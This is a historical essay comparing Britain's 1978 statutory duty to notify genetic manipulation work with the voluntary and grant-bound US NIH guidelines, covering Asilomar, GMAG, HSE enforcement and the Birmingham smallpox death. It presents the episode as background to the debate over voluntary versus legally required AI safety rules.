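# Britain's 1978 genetic manipulation regulations, the voluntary US guidelines, and the debate over AI safety rules

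## Why did genetic manipulation come under safety rules in the 1970s?

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources in the laboratory, work that British officials called "genetic manipulation". It became practical in the early 1970s, and by the end of the decade both Britain and the United States had safety rules for it. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded and that private companies followed by choice. Britain made its rules law. From 1 August 1978 the Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations required everyone who did the work, in companies as well as universities, to notify the authorities before they began. People now cite the episode when they argue over whether AI companies' safety commitments should be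 voluntary or required by law.

### The technique and the fears

The technique depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. Some leave "sticky" ends, so two pieces cut by the same enzyme will join even if they come from unrelated organisms. A researcher uses such an enzyme to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome, and inserts the foreign piece. A bacterium then takes up the ring and copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University, Herbert Boyer of the University of California at San Francisco and their colleagues had joined DNA from two plasmids in this way by the spring of 1973, according to Russell's 1984 doctoral thesis, *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*.

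Many of the early worries arose because the usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in newborn hamsters, though scientists thought it safe in people. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where an instructor, Robert Pollack, worried that the altered bacteria might get into a person, multiply in the gut and carry the virus with them. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that he was concerned this might cause human cancers. Berg consulted widely and dropped the experiment, partly because he also doubted that the viral genes would work inside a bacterium.

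Another concern was antibiotic resistance. Bacteria pass genes to one another, so a resistance gene that a researcher added to harmless laboratory bacteria could end up in species that cause disease. Scientists also worried about "shotgun experiments", in which a researcher cuts an animal's DNA into fragments and grows them in bacteria without knowing what most of them do. Some stretches of mammalian DNA looked very like tumour viruses, and scientists speculated that only their position among other genes kept them inactive. The researchers did not always have much experience with germs. Many had trained as biochemists and, as participants at a 1973 meeting on biohazards noted, tended to treat a virus as another chemical reagent. The Cambridge molecular biologist Sydney Brenner contrasted the field with motoring, warning that its "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious"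 (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

All of this was conjecture. Cohen, who signed the 1974 call for a pause, complained in 1979 that the signatories had only been able to say that they could not rule out a hazard, which was true of virtually any experiment. Russell replies that one has to judge the signatories by what they knew at the time, and that they were asking for research to settle the matter. Cohen also overlooks how specific the fears were. A host organism that lives in people and exchanges genes with organisms around it offered a plausible path from the laboratory to the public, which most experiments do not. Taylor, an official of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety inspectorate, took a similar view after nearly two decades of experience. The fears for human health had faded by then, but in *Regulatory Oversight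 of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* Taylor still called them "absolutely correct and proper matters for concern" in their day.

### From a pause to graded precautions

Scientists themselves raised the alarm. In June 1973 Boyer described the new technique at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual American meeting, and 78 of some 90 participants voted to send a letter of concern to the National Academy of Sciences. The vote to publish it was closer, 48 to 42. The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published what became known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily postpone experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They urged caution, but not a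 halt, in linking other animal DNA in this way. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to devise guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Scientists faced no penalty for ignoring the request. Russell concludes that the worldwide pause did take place, but the NIH later based its evidence for it on informal word from the field and a check of published papers, which was very unlikely to reveal anyone who worked quietly. In July 1975, while Britain still lacked a code of practice, a *Nature* editorial reported an admission at an Oxford meeting that some scientists had already begun. Smaller private arrangements had worked less well. Cohen supplied his plasmid only to researchers who promised not to put tumour viruses into it, but this control failed once useful plasmids became available elsewhere. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at one of the NIH's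 institutes, wanted assurances from anyone who received his viruses, but found that some recipients passed samples on without obtaining the same assurances. Instead of relying on goodwill, Britain's Medical Research Council, a public funder, banned the two kinds of deferred experiment and the animal-DNA experiments in all the work it sponsored.

The international meeting took place in late February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, nearly all of them working scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of reporters. The organisers limited the agenda to technical questions of health and safety, leaving out weapons and wider ethical questions. Berg's group had already cut a paragraph on biological warfare from drafts of its letter.

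Two Nobel laureates at the meeting argued against any regulation. Joshua Lederberg said that delaying research would delay its benefits, and James Watson appealed to academic freedom. On the third evening the lawyers spoke, and they worried the scientists more than anyone else had. One of them, Capron, argued that the public had a right to act through its legislature, even if it made mistakes. Another, Dworkin, raised the legal liability of institutions and suggested that federal workplace safety law might apply to laboratories. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the next day the participants voted overwhelmingly for an amended version. In Cobb's reading, they accepted rules that no law required because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher.

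The participants replaced the pause with the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four grades, from minimal to high risk, and set precautions for each. Experiments joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature could generally go ahead under the ordinary practice of a clinical laboratory. Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria called for a moderate-risk laboratory and, in most cases, a weakened host. The participants still put off a few experiments altogether, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make something harmful. They expected the precautions to change as knowledge improved, and Brenner thought a good guideline would be one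 that scientists later relaxed.

### Containment in the two countries

Containment means keeping an organism from escaping, and the Asilomar scheme combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment consists of equipment and buildings, such as safety cabinets, filters on the exhaust air, rooms at lower pressure than the corridor so that air flows inward, and, at the highest level, airlocks and showers. Biological containment weakens the organism itself. Researchers use a bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory and a plasmid that cannot move into other hosts, so that an escape does no harm even if a filter leaks or a worker makes a mistake. The participants insisted that researchers test a "disarmed" host rigorously before relying on it.

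The NIH guidelines, which the agency described as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a laboratory fit for extremely dangerous microbes. The biological levels were EK1, the standard K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*; EK2, strains with genetic defects that made survival outside the laboratory practically impossible; and EK3, strains of that kind that had also passed field tests. Researchers could use a lower physical level if they used a safer host, and vice versa. For shotgun experiments with DNA from non-embryonic primate tissue, for example, the guidelines allowed either P4 with an EK2 host or P3 with an EK3 host. Both options were hard to use at first, because few P4 laboratories existed and the NIH had not yet certified any EK3 host.

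The British scheme came from the Williams Report of August 1976, a code of practice that also led to the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), a committee to assess proposed experiments. The scheme too had four grades of physical containment, Categories I to IV, but they did not match the American levels one to one. The table draws on a 1976 comparison that Russell reproduces.

| American level | British category | How they compare | What the laboratory needed |
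|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | None | No British equivalent | No special construction |
| P2 | Category I | British stricter | P2: no special construction. Category I: a safety cabinet or fume cupboard with filtered exhaust |
| P3 | Category II | Roughly equal | A room away from general traffic, under negative pressure |
| None | Category III | No American equivalent | The Category II features plus an airlock, filters on all exhaust air and sterilisation of all effluent |
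| P4 | Category IV | Equal | An airlock with a shower, a double-door steriliser and sterilisation of all effluent |

British physical precautions were stricter on the whole than the American ones, but the Williams Report covered biological containment in less detail (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). The American guidelines ruled out some experiments for the time being and listed the rest in enough detail for a lead researcher to look up the required containment level, whereas the British code ruled out none and left each case to GMAG. Still, the two systems were versions of the same approach. A committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization, an association of leading scientists, compared them in detail and left each European country free to choose between them, which it would hardly have done if it had thought either one unsafe.

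The larger difference between the British and American rules was in legal force and coverage, and events earlier in the decade help to explain it. In March 1973 a technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox, and two hospital visitors who came into contact with her died. Huzair (2020), in *Risk and regulatory culture*, argues that laboratory accidents of this kind led British policymakers to see genetic manipulation chiefly as a matter of workers' safety. Britain also had a workplace safety Act, passed in 1974, that already covered universities, while American officials had no comparable law to use.

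### Three questions to ask of a safety rule

The labels "mandatory" and "voluntary" describe the contrast between the British and US rules poorly, because a rule can be compulsory for one laboratory and optional for the one next door. It is clearer to ask whom a rule binds, what they must do, and what happens if they don't do it. The answers separate four kinds of rule, and the history of genetic manipulation has examples of each.

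The Asilomar participants urged individual scientists to use their proposals "as a guide" until national bodies had written codes of practice. Scientists who ignored them risked their colleagues' disapproval but faced no formal penalty.

When the NIH (1976) released its guidelines, it announced that they would govern research in its own laboratories and in those of its grantees and contractors. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which briefs Congress, later described the original version as binding only on research that the NIH supported. The containment rules were compulsory in practice for funded researchers, who could lose their funds for breaking them, but a company with no grant had no NIH funds to lose. The Medical Research Council's ban during the pause also applied only to research it funded.

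A duty to notify requires everyone the law names, whoever pays for the work, to tell an authority what they plan before they start. Britain's 1978 Regulations required them to notify both GMAG and the HSE, and Taylor lists inspection, enforcement action and prosecution among the HSE's powers. But someone who has given proper notice has met the duty, even if no official has approved the experiment.

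Under a licensing rule, work cannot lawfully begin until the authority approves it, so an unconvinced official can stop it by not answering. Taylor describes such a rule in the European law that followed around 1990, which required specific approval from a national authority for each experimental release of a modified organism into the environment.

The kind of rule does not determine how strict the precautions are, since a guideline, a grant condition and a licence could all call for the same P3 laboratory. The four kinds also cannot be ranked simply from weak to strong. A duty to notify can apply to far more people than a grant condition, but on its own it requires them only to report their plans, whereas a grantee has to meet the containment standard. The effect of the British duty therefore depended heavily on what GMAG and the inspectors did after they received a notice.

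## What did British law require, and how was it enforced?

Britain could make notification compulsory in 1978 without a new Act of Parliament because the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, though unrelated to genetics in its origins, already let ministers make regulations for almost any workplace.

### An Act already on the books

In May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee on workplace safety under Lord Robens, a trade unionist and Labour politician. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain. The committee concluded in 1972 that the main cause was apathy among employers and workers, and that too many detailed rules could make the apathy worse. As Huzair recounts, it wanted employers and workers to regulate themselves more. It also wanted safety law to cover all workplaces, including universities and research institutes, instead of only the traditionally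 dangerous industries.

Parliament put many of these ideas into the 1974 Act, which rests on general duties. An employer must protect employees' health and safety as far as is "reasonably practicable", and must also protect other people whom the work could endanger. Taylor explains that this means weighing cost, trouble and time against the risk. A new Health and Safety Commission, with members from unions, employers and local authorities, would propose regulations, and the HSE would inspect workplaces and enforce the law. The reform thus provided the power to compel laboratories, although its designers had trusted in self-regulation. From April 1975 the Act applied to every laboratory in industry, government, hospitals and universities, as a minister later reminded MPs, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

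The London smallpox outbreak of 1973 had meanwhile drawn officials' attention to laboratories. The technician who caught the disease had watched a colleague harvest the virus on 28 February. She fell ill on 11 March and went into a public ward with suspected meningitis. Doctors identified the disease as smallpox only because her worried superior took a skin sample during visiting hours, and the diagnosis did not come until 23 March. By then she had infected two visitors who died. An inquiry led to a working party under Sir George Godber and then to the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group (DPAG), a small committee of experts that vetted laboratories under voluntary arrangements. So when the Berg letter appeared in July 1974, British officials were already discussing how to stop germs escaping from laboratories.

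### From voluntary controls to a duty to notify

Within a week of the letter's publication in *Nature*, the body that advised the government on research funding announced a working party under the botanist Lord Ashby. The group took only five months to conclude that the hazards were less serious than some members had first thought, and that work should go ahead with voluntary precautions. It proposed a safety officer for each laboratory and a central advisory service. A science magazine titled its lead editorial "Not Good Enough", because the work would resume before anyone had developed the safeguards. Ashby's group had also overlooked the new Act, which could have been used to make safeguards compulsory.

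The next working party corrected this. Its chairman, the bacteriologist Sir Robert Williams, had served on both the Ashby and Godber groups, and he took evidence from trade unions and employers as well as scientists. Fred Mulley, the education secretary, summarised the Williams Report for MPs in August 1976. According to his answer in Hansard (1976), the working party wanted laboratories to carry out experiments only with the "knowledge and agreement" of a central advisory group. The scheme would be voluntary at first so that it could begin at once. Regulations under the 1974 Act would then require laboratories to notify the advisory group before starting work. The working party therefore wanted the code of practice to require the advisory group's agreement but the law to require only notice, and the eventual Regulations also required only notice.

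The government delayed the report for three months so that the Health and Safety Commission could publish draft regulations on the same day. The Commission's draft required notice of any work intended or likely to change an organism's genetic make-up. Critics pointed out that this covered making yoghurt, spraying roses with pesticide and human procreation. It also covered breeding methods that geneticists had used for years without harm. Scientists also objected that laboratories would report to the HSE, which would leave GMAG advising the inspectorate without the close link to laboratories that Williams had intended. In *New Scientist*, Roger Lewin described "gloom, anger and fear" among researchers. The Commission settled on a workable definition only after consulting GMAG.

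GMAG first met in December 1976, twenty months before the Regulations, and laboratories reported their plans voluntarily in the meantime. By mid-February 1978 it had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, some of them industrial. Of these, 31 were for Category I, the lowest level of containment, 40 for Category II, 27 for Category III and four for Category IV. *New rules for genetic biologists* (1978), a report in The Press on the coming law, gave a similar total. Laboratories did use the voluntary scheme, but these figures do not show how many failed to report. Those that did report knew that ministers planned to make notification compulsory.

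### What the 1978 Regulations required

The Regulations applied to anyone who intended to carry out genetic manipulation. The 1974 Act dealt with people "at work", and a research student is not an employee, so the Regulations widened the meaning of "work" to include genetic manipulation by anyone, whether employed, self-employed or neither. *The Genetic Manipulation Regulations 1989*, which replaced them, also define "work" to include any activity involving genetic manipulation, and give a person who is neither an employer nor an employee the safety duties of a self-employed person.

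The definition of genetic manipulation was now much narrower than in the 1976 draft. As Stewart reported in *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering*, it covered only work in which a vector, such as a plasmid or virus, carries the new genetic material into the host, so it excluded putting DNA directly into a cell.

Before starting, a researcher had to notify both GMAG and the HSE, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1979). GMAG then advised on the containment category after considering the experiment, the laboratory's facilities, and the training and experience of the staff and the safety officer. The Williams Report had given only examples of how to categorise experiments, so GMAG built up a kind of case law from its decisions. The group considered only safety. One member, the bacteriologist Mark Richmond, told MPs that it had agreed early on not to judge the scientific merit of proposals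 or their social effects.

The HSE inspected laboratories and enforced the regulations. Its inspectors had to visit a laboratory before Category III or IV work could begin, and GMAG members often joined them. Work in Categories I and II could start without a visit. By January 1979 the HSE had three specialist inspectors for genetic manipulation, who could call on its general inspectors and medical advisers. On a first visit they interviewed the laboratory's safety committee and employees' representatives at length, partly to encourage them to keep watch afterwards. The HSE could also make unannounced visits, but it had no formal programme of return inspections.

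### Who sat on GMAG

Unlike most expert committees of the time, GMAG included non-experts, which was meant to win public trust. The plan gave eight seats to scientific and medical experts, four to trade unionists, four to members representing the public interest and two to management. Some accounts say a nineteenth seat was for the chairman, while Huzair says it was for a representative of university heads. The education secretary, Shirley Williams, announced the first members on 8 December 1976 (Hansard, 1976). Her list has someone who fits each description, as it includes both the chairman, Sir Gordon Wolstenholme, and Sir Brian Windeyer, a former vice-chancellor of the University of London.

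The list also shows that the group broadened only after it was set up. Only thirteen people are on it. Seven are professors or research directors in virology, genetics or microbiology, and two work for the drug and chemical companies Beecham and ICI. None is a trade unionist, because the government had not finished consulting on who should represent employees.

Ministers also decided which members stayed. Jerome Ravetz, a historian and philosopher of science, held a public-interest seat and was fairly critical of official policy. After two years the government asked him to stand down to preserve "balance and continuity", although two of the other three public-interest members wanted to leave anyway. Seats for outsiders gave the unions and the public a voice in safety decisions, but the public-interest members had no organisation to insist that they stay.

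### How advice acquired legal weight

No regulation obliged a laboratory to follow GMAG's advice, but the advice carried weight because of the general duties in the 1974 Act. The group was urged to attach a disclaimer in case the education secretary was held liable for bad advice, although its members were willing to defend their advice in court.

Suppose that GMAG placed an experiment in Category III, which called for an airlock, and the laboratory went ahead without one. If the laboratory had given notice, it had complied with the 1978 Regulations. But under the Act, its employer still had to do whatever was reasonably practicable to protect staff and the public, and GMAG had advised that the experiment needed an airlock. Taylor explains that HSE inspectors used GMAG's guidance as the standard for compliance with the Act. An inspector could order improvements, prohibit the work or prosecute.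 The employer could argue that its own precautions were good enough, but it would be contradicting the national expert body.

The same arrangement let the precautions change without new legislation. When an MP asked in 1980 what would happen if GMAG relaxed its guidelines, the government replied that the experiments would remain subject to the 1974 Act (Hansard, 1980). Asked the next year whether the law ensured proper containment for every experiment, a minister said only that it did "so far as possible" (Hansard, 1981).

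### Secrets, upgrades and products

Companies were the hardest group to bring into the scheme. They feared that describing an experiment to GMAG would count as publishing it and so ruin a later patent application. They also worried that GMAG members with links to management or unions at rival firms would learn their plans. Members had signed the Official Secrets Act, which protected government property but did little for a company's secrets. The trade unionists refused to sign any promise that might conflict with their duty to the workers they represented. GMAG was under pressure to find a solution because multinational firms could take their research abroad.

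Shirley Williams told MPs that GMAG had adopted a special procedure on 16 December 1977 for a six-month trial (Hansard, 1978). A company could ask the chairman to treat a proposal as commercially sensitive. If he agreed, it went only to members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a declaration of confidentiality. The union members abstained in the vote and had not signed by the following month, so they could not see these proposals. GMAG also obtained an assurance that telling the group about an experiment would not count as prior disclosure under patent law.

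MPs on the Select Committee on Science and Technology disliked the arrangement because they thought it created "first and second class members". Shirley Williams defended it as "probably the furthest any country has gone" in regulating private research of this kind. The procedure affected few proposals, and the excluded members were not the best placed to judge technical details. The HSE also received notice of the work and could inspect it. But the unions had wanted seats so that someone independent of management could see what workers would be handling, and the procedure removed that check when a company had most reason for secrecy. After a year, GMAG conceded that the scheme was "not ideal" but reported that industry had cooperated with reasonable goodwill.

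A laboratory could also get round the system by changing an experiment after reporting it, for example from Category II to Category III. Because Category II work needed no prior visit, no inspector would have seen the room. In the February 1978 figures, 71 of the 102 proposals were in Categories I and II. The HSE considered such behaviour unlikely. A researcher who tried it would risk an unannounced visit, and scientists have to publish their results, which would reveal what they had done. The argument about publication is convincing for universities but much weaker for companies, which had asked for secrecy to keep competitors from seeing their work.

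The third gap was in the Regulations themselves. They covered making a modified organism but not using it later, so a company that grew an existing organism in a large industrial tank did not have to report it under them. In June 1978 the MP Leo Abse asked why. John Grant, a junior employment minister, replied in Hansard (1978) that the 1974 Act already gave the means of protecting workers and the public from such products, and that the HSE would keep the need for more regulations under review. The Act's general duties did provide those means, but they did not guarantee that the HSE would learn about the work in advance. GMAG expected users to notify it anyway, because they would want its advice.

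### Smallpox in Birmingham

Ten days after the Regulations came into force, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at Birmingham University, fell ill with smallpox. She died on 11 September 1978. Her mother caught the disease and survived. Parker worked on the floor above a laboratory where Professor Henry Bedson studied smallpox virus, and the government asked the microbiologist R. A. Shooter to investigate. Bedson took his own life, so the investigators could not interview him.

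Bedson's smallpox laboratory in Birmingham came under DPAG's voluntary arrangements for dangerous germs, not the new genetic manipulation regulations. *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) noted that even hybrid pox viruses, made by infecting one culture with two viruses, fell outside the legal definition of genetic manipulation. A DPAG inspector visited in February 1976, when no smallpox work was under way. The laboratory had no airlock, shower, double-door steriliser or changing facilities, but he let this pass because Bedson was known as an experienced and careful virologist. The two men spent most of the visit discussing smallpox research. The World Health Organization later told Bedson that it would stop supporting the work after 1978, and he hurried to finish it.

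The HSE prosecuted the university under section 2 of the 1974 Act, which sets out an employer's duty to its own staff. The pending case delayed publication of the investigators' report, as the social services secretary explained in a letter reproduced in Hansard (1979). The magistrates dismissed the case and gave no public reasons. When the report appeared in July 1980, the government conceded in its foreword that the route of infection remained unexplained and that the university rejected much of the investigators' assessment. Four of the six investigators were members of DPAG, whose inspection they had to judge.

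People at the time took the death as proof that voluntary controls had failed. Ministers accepted the substance of Shooter's report and promised regulations requiring laboratories to notify the HSE of work with the most dangerous germs. But a duty to notify would not by itself have saved Parker, because DPAG already knew about the laboratory and had inspected it. The inspection failed because the inspector deferred to a colleague. That is a better argument for independent inspectors than for compulsory notices alone, and the 1978 Regulations did provide such inspectors for genetic manipulation. The university also already had legal duties under the 1974 Act, but the HSE took it to court and lost. Officials concluded that penalties might be hard to impose after an accident, though the publicity of a prosecution or public inquiry could still deter a university.

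Soon afterwards, HSE inspectors working with DPAG found that the Central Public Health Laboratory at Colindale, in London, needed better safeguards. The Act bound the laboratory, but the HSE could not prosecute it because it belonged to the Crown. The inspectors instead issued special Crown notices, and the laboratory agreed to stop work with the most dangerous germs until it had made the improvements and the HSE consented. This stopped the work before anyone was hurt, whereas the Birmingham prosecution came after a death and ended without a conviction.

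### The changes of 1984 and 1989

By the early 1980s most experts thought the hazards of genetic manipulation were real but smaller than they had once feared, and industry was starting to use the technique on a large scale. The government gave both reasons in Hansard when it announced that it would abolish GMAG. The Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation, first chaired by Sir Robert Williams, replaced it in 1984 under the Health and Safety Commission. The new committee kept seats for employers and unions but not for public-interest members. The duty to notify remained, but it still didn't cover products, so the HSE set up voluntary schemes for notifying large-scale use and the release of modified organisms. As late as February 1989, a minister told MPs that notice before a release was "often voluntary" (Hansard, 1989).

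New Regulations came into force on 1 November 1989. Taylor, who was secretary to the new committee and so had a stake in its reputation, called the voluntary schemes successful. Officials replaced them partly to maintain public confidence and partly because the 1978 Regulations had become technically defective in law and their definition of genetic manipulation no longer fit the methods developed over the previous decade. The table lists the changes as Taylor described them.

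| Activity | Before November 1989 | From November 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a modified organism in a laboratory | Compulsory notice | Compulsory notice in advance for the two higher containment levels; for the two lower levels, a first notice for the site and then a yearly return |
| Large-scale use | Voluntary notice | Compulsory notice in advance, except for low-risk work, which needs only a first notice for the site and a yearly return |
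| Release into the environment | Often voluntary notice | Compulsory notice at least 90 days in advance |
| Risk assessment and a local safety committee | Official guidance | Legal requirements |

The law now covered more activities but required less for the safest ones. Under the voluntary scheme, companies had been expected to give notice before any large-scale use. The compulsory rules did not require this notice for organisms that could not survive outside the tank or compete in the environment, and HSE officials presented the change as a cut in industry's paperwork.

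## How voluntary were the US guidelines, and what difference did British law make?

The American guidelines were compulsory for scientists with NIH grants. In one respect they were also stricter than the British duty to notify, because under the 1976 version grantees could not start until other people had reviewed their plans.

### What a grant condition could reach

The researcher first estimated the hazard and chose the containment. The university had to set up a local committee, later called an institutional biosafety committee, which certified to the NIH that the laboratory met the conditions. The NIH panel that judged a proposal's scientific merit also assessed the hazard independently. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in 1981 that a local committee and an NIH office originally had to review every permitted experiment before it began. Fredrickson,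 the NIH's director, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that investigators particularly disliked needing the agency's approval for every change to a project already under way.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the director on the rules. It proposed revisions, certified weakened host organisms and considered exceptions, such as cultures of more than 10 litres. Unlike GMAG, it did not assign a containment level to every experiment in the country, but it did review some individual cases. One application failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin, and the committee turned it down because a member happened to know the species.

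The RAC began as a committee of 14 scientists and added two lay members in 1976. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the December 1978 revision of the guidelines enlarged it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or occupational health. Each local committee also had to include at least two people from outside its institution.

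Other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines for research they funded. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, credits an interagency committee with securing their agreement. The agreement was a matter of policy, however, and two agencies initially reserved the right to depart from it. The National Science Foundation used that right to fund an experiment with a yeast that the NIH had not certified, though later revisions removed the discrepancy. By 1981, a university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply the guidelines to all such research on its premises, whoever funded it.

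Some cities and states made the guidelines law. In 1976, Harvard's plan for a new laboratory led the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to call a moratorium on work at the two highest containment levels. The council appointed a review board of seven residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977. Talbot lists five more towns and cities that made the guidelines mandatory, including Princeton and Berkeley, and says New York State and Maryland also passed laws.

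### Breaches and penalties

The NIH could suspend or end a grant for violations, but it had little means of detecting them. Its staff inspected only the highest-containment laboratories, so it relied on institutions to report themselves. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found that among the younger researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

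By 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations, none of which had threatened health or the environment. In the first two, the NIH accepted that the researchers had misunderstood the guidelines. It was still investigating the third, in which the researcher's own graduate students seem to have been the first to raise questions. *Nature* reported that this affair had forced a resignation. The office drew no firm conclusion about compliance, because the small number of reports could mean either that the rules worked or that violations went unnoticed. However, a Senate report concluded that some researchers had clearly relied on their own judgement of safety instead of the NIH's.

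### Why Congress did not bring companies in

The NIH guidelines did not bind a private company that took no federal money and worked where no local law applied. The NIH could have sought formal regulations, but Fredrickson preferred guidelines because he thought they would be easier to change and did not want a research agency to become a regulator. He met about thirty industry representatives in June 1976 and found them reluctant to commit themselves, partly because they suspected that the guidelines would become law. Eli Lilly promised to follow their "intent and spirit" and had already built a P3 laboratory, but added that it would exceed the 10-litre limit without hesitation if satisfied that the work was safe.

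The interagency committee looked for a way to cover everyone under existing law. The federal workplace safety Act did not protect the self-employed, and it covered state employees only in the 24 states that had opted in. The law on toxic chemicals exempted small quantities used in research. Two environmental groups had petitioned the health secretary to make the guidelines binding at once under his power to control communicable diseases, but the committee expected opponents to challenge so broad a use of that power in court. In March 1977 it recommended a new statute under which researchers would register projects, laboratories would need licences and inspectors would enforce a single national standard.

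The administration's bill followed on 1 April. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* called it "precedent setting" because it would require researchers to register projects before starting them, whether their funding was public or private. The United States thus came close to adopting a duty like Britain's 16 months before the British one took effect.

Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Their sponsors disagreed about much, including whether federal law should override stricter local rules or protect the right of places like Cambridge to set them. Scientists had paid little attention until February, when the NIH invited their leaders to read draft provisions that included heavy penalties. They then lobbied hard against the bills. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House commerce committee, replied that the aim was only to cover researchers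 whom the guidelines did not, although he admitted that some drafts went further.

Scientific opinion was also changing. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting random pieces of animal DNA into the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn it into a germ that could cause epidemics. Sheldon Krimsky, a member of the RAC, later objected that the chairman's summary made the findings sound more reassuring than they were. The participants had not settled whether the strain could pass its new genes to other bacteria in the gut. But the summary reached Congress's advisers and the press as legislators were losing interest. Two bills cleared their committees, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

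The objections to licences and heavy penalties do not fully explain the outcome. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a much simpler bill that would have required anyone outside the guidelines to notify the health department of their work. This requirement was very close to the British rule, but Congress took no action on the bill either.

### How companies volunteered

While the bills were pending, officials considered using patents to bind companies to the guidelines. Universities owned many inventions from federally funded research and could make compliance a condition of any licence. Most industry commentators found this acceptable as a stopgap. The National Institutes of Health included wording for such a condition in *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) but judged it an inadequate substitute for legislation, since it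 would affect only companies that wanted a licence.

In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support mandatory compliance by institutions that the NIH did not fund. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, went ahead with a voluntary scheme instead, and the NIH added it to the guidelines in January 1980. A company could register its projects, ask the NIH to certify a new host organism, and have the agency check that its biosafety committee met the requirements. The scheme also protected trade secrets. Fifty-one companies had registered their committees by 1983. Several had also submitted plans for large-scale production of substances such as human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and the NIH approved the plans after the RAC had studied them.

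Companies were not legally required to follow the guidelines, but they were under pressure to do so. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care. Companies also wanted to avoid giving Congress a reason to revive the bills. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any company had broken the guidelines, but it worried that newcomers who had not lived through the period when legislation seemed inevitable might take shortcuts to catch up.

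The scheme had weaknesses that goodwill could not fix. The RAC reviewed industrial plans for more than a year before it had an expert in fermentation, which companies used to grow organisms in bulk. Some members refused to attend the closed sessions that protected commercial secrets, so the committee heard a narrower range of opinion, much as GMAG did when it excluded its union members. NIH staff inspected at least one factory, but from September 1980 each company's own committee judged whether its plant met the standard. No one could impose a penalty. Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee seemed to endorse projects over which it had no authority.

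In 1981 two scientists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed turning the NIH guidelines into a voluntary code for everyone, with no penalties. After months of debate, the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Compliance stayed voluntary for other institutions, and the guidelines published in the Federal Register (1994) still had a separate section headed "Voluntary Compliance".

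### One experiment in two countries

Suppose that in September 1978 a drug company with no public grant was planning an experiment at Category III, Britain's second-highest containment level. The British Regulations had been in force for a month, and the American voluntary scheme would not begin for more than a year.

| Stage | In Britain | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | The company must notify GMAG and the HSE. It may ask GMAG's chairman to treat the plan as commercially sensitive. | The company need not tell any federal body. It may set up a biosafety committee. |
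| Choosing containment | GMAG advises on the category after looking at the experiment, the laboratory and the staff. | The company may consult the 1976 guidelines and choose for itself. |
| Checking the laboratory | An HSE inspector must visit before work begins. | No federal inspector visits under the guidelines. |
| Ignoring the advice | The HSE can order improvements, prohibit the work or prosecute under the 1974 Act. | The NIH has no grant to withdraw. |
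| After an accident | The company may face prosecution, with GMAG's advice as evidence against it. | Injured people may sue, with the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done. |

A laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would also have had to follow the city's rules. Elsewhere, a cautious American company might have taken the same precautions as a British one. The practical difference was greatest before work began, when a British inspector would visit the laboratory, while an American official might not know it existed. The difference would have been smaller for Category I and II experiments, which needed no prior visit.

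### A new way of judging risk

Both countries at first set containment largely by how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. Primate DNA required stricter precautions than frog DNA because it was thought more likely to carry something harmful to people. On 9 November 1978 GMAG published a different approach in *Nature* and invited comments. The new approach, developed from an idea of Sydney Brenner's, was to trace the steps by which an escaped organism might hurt someone.

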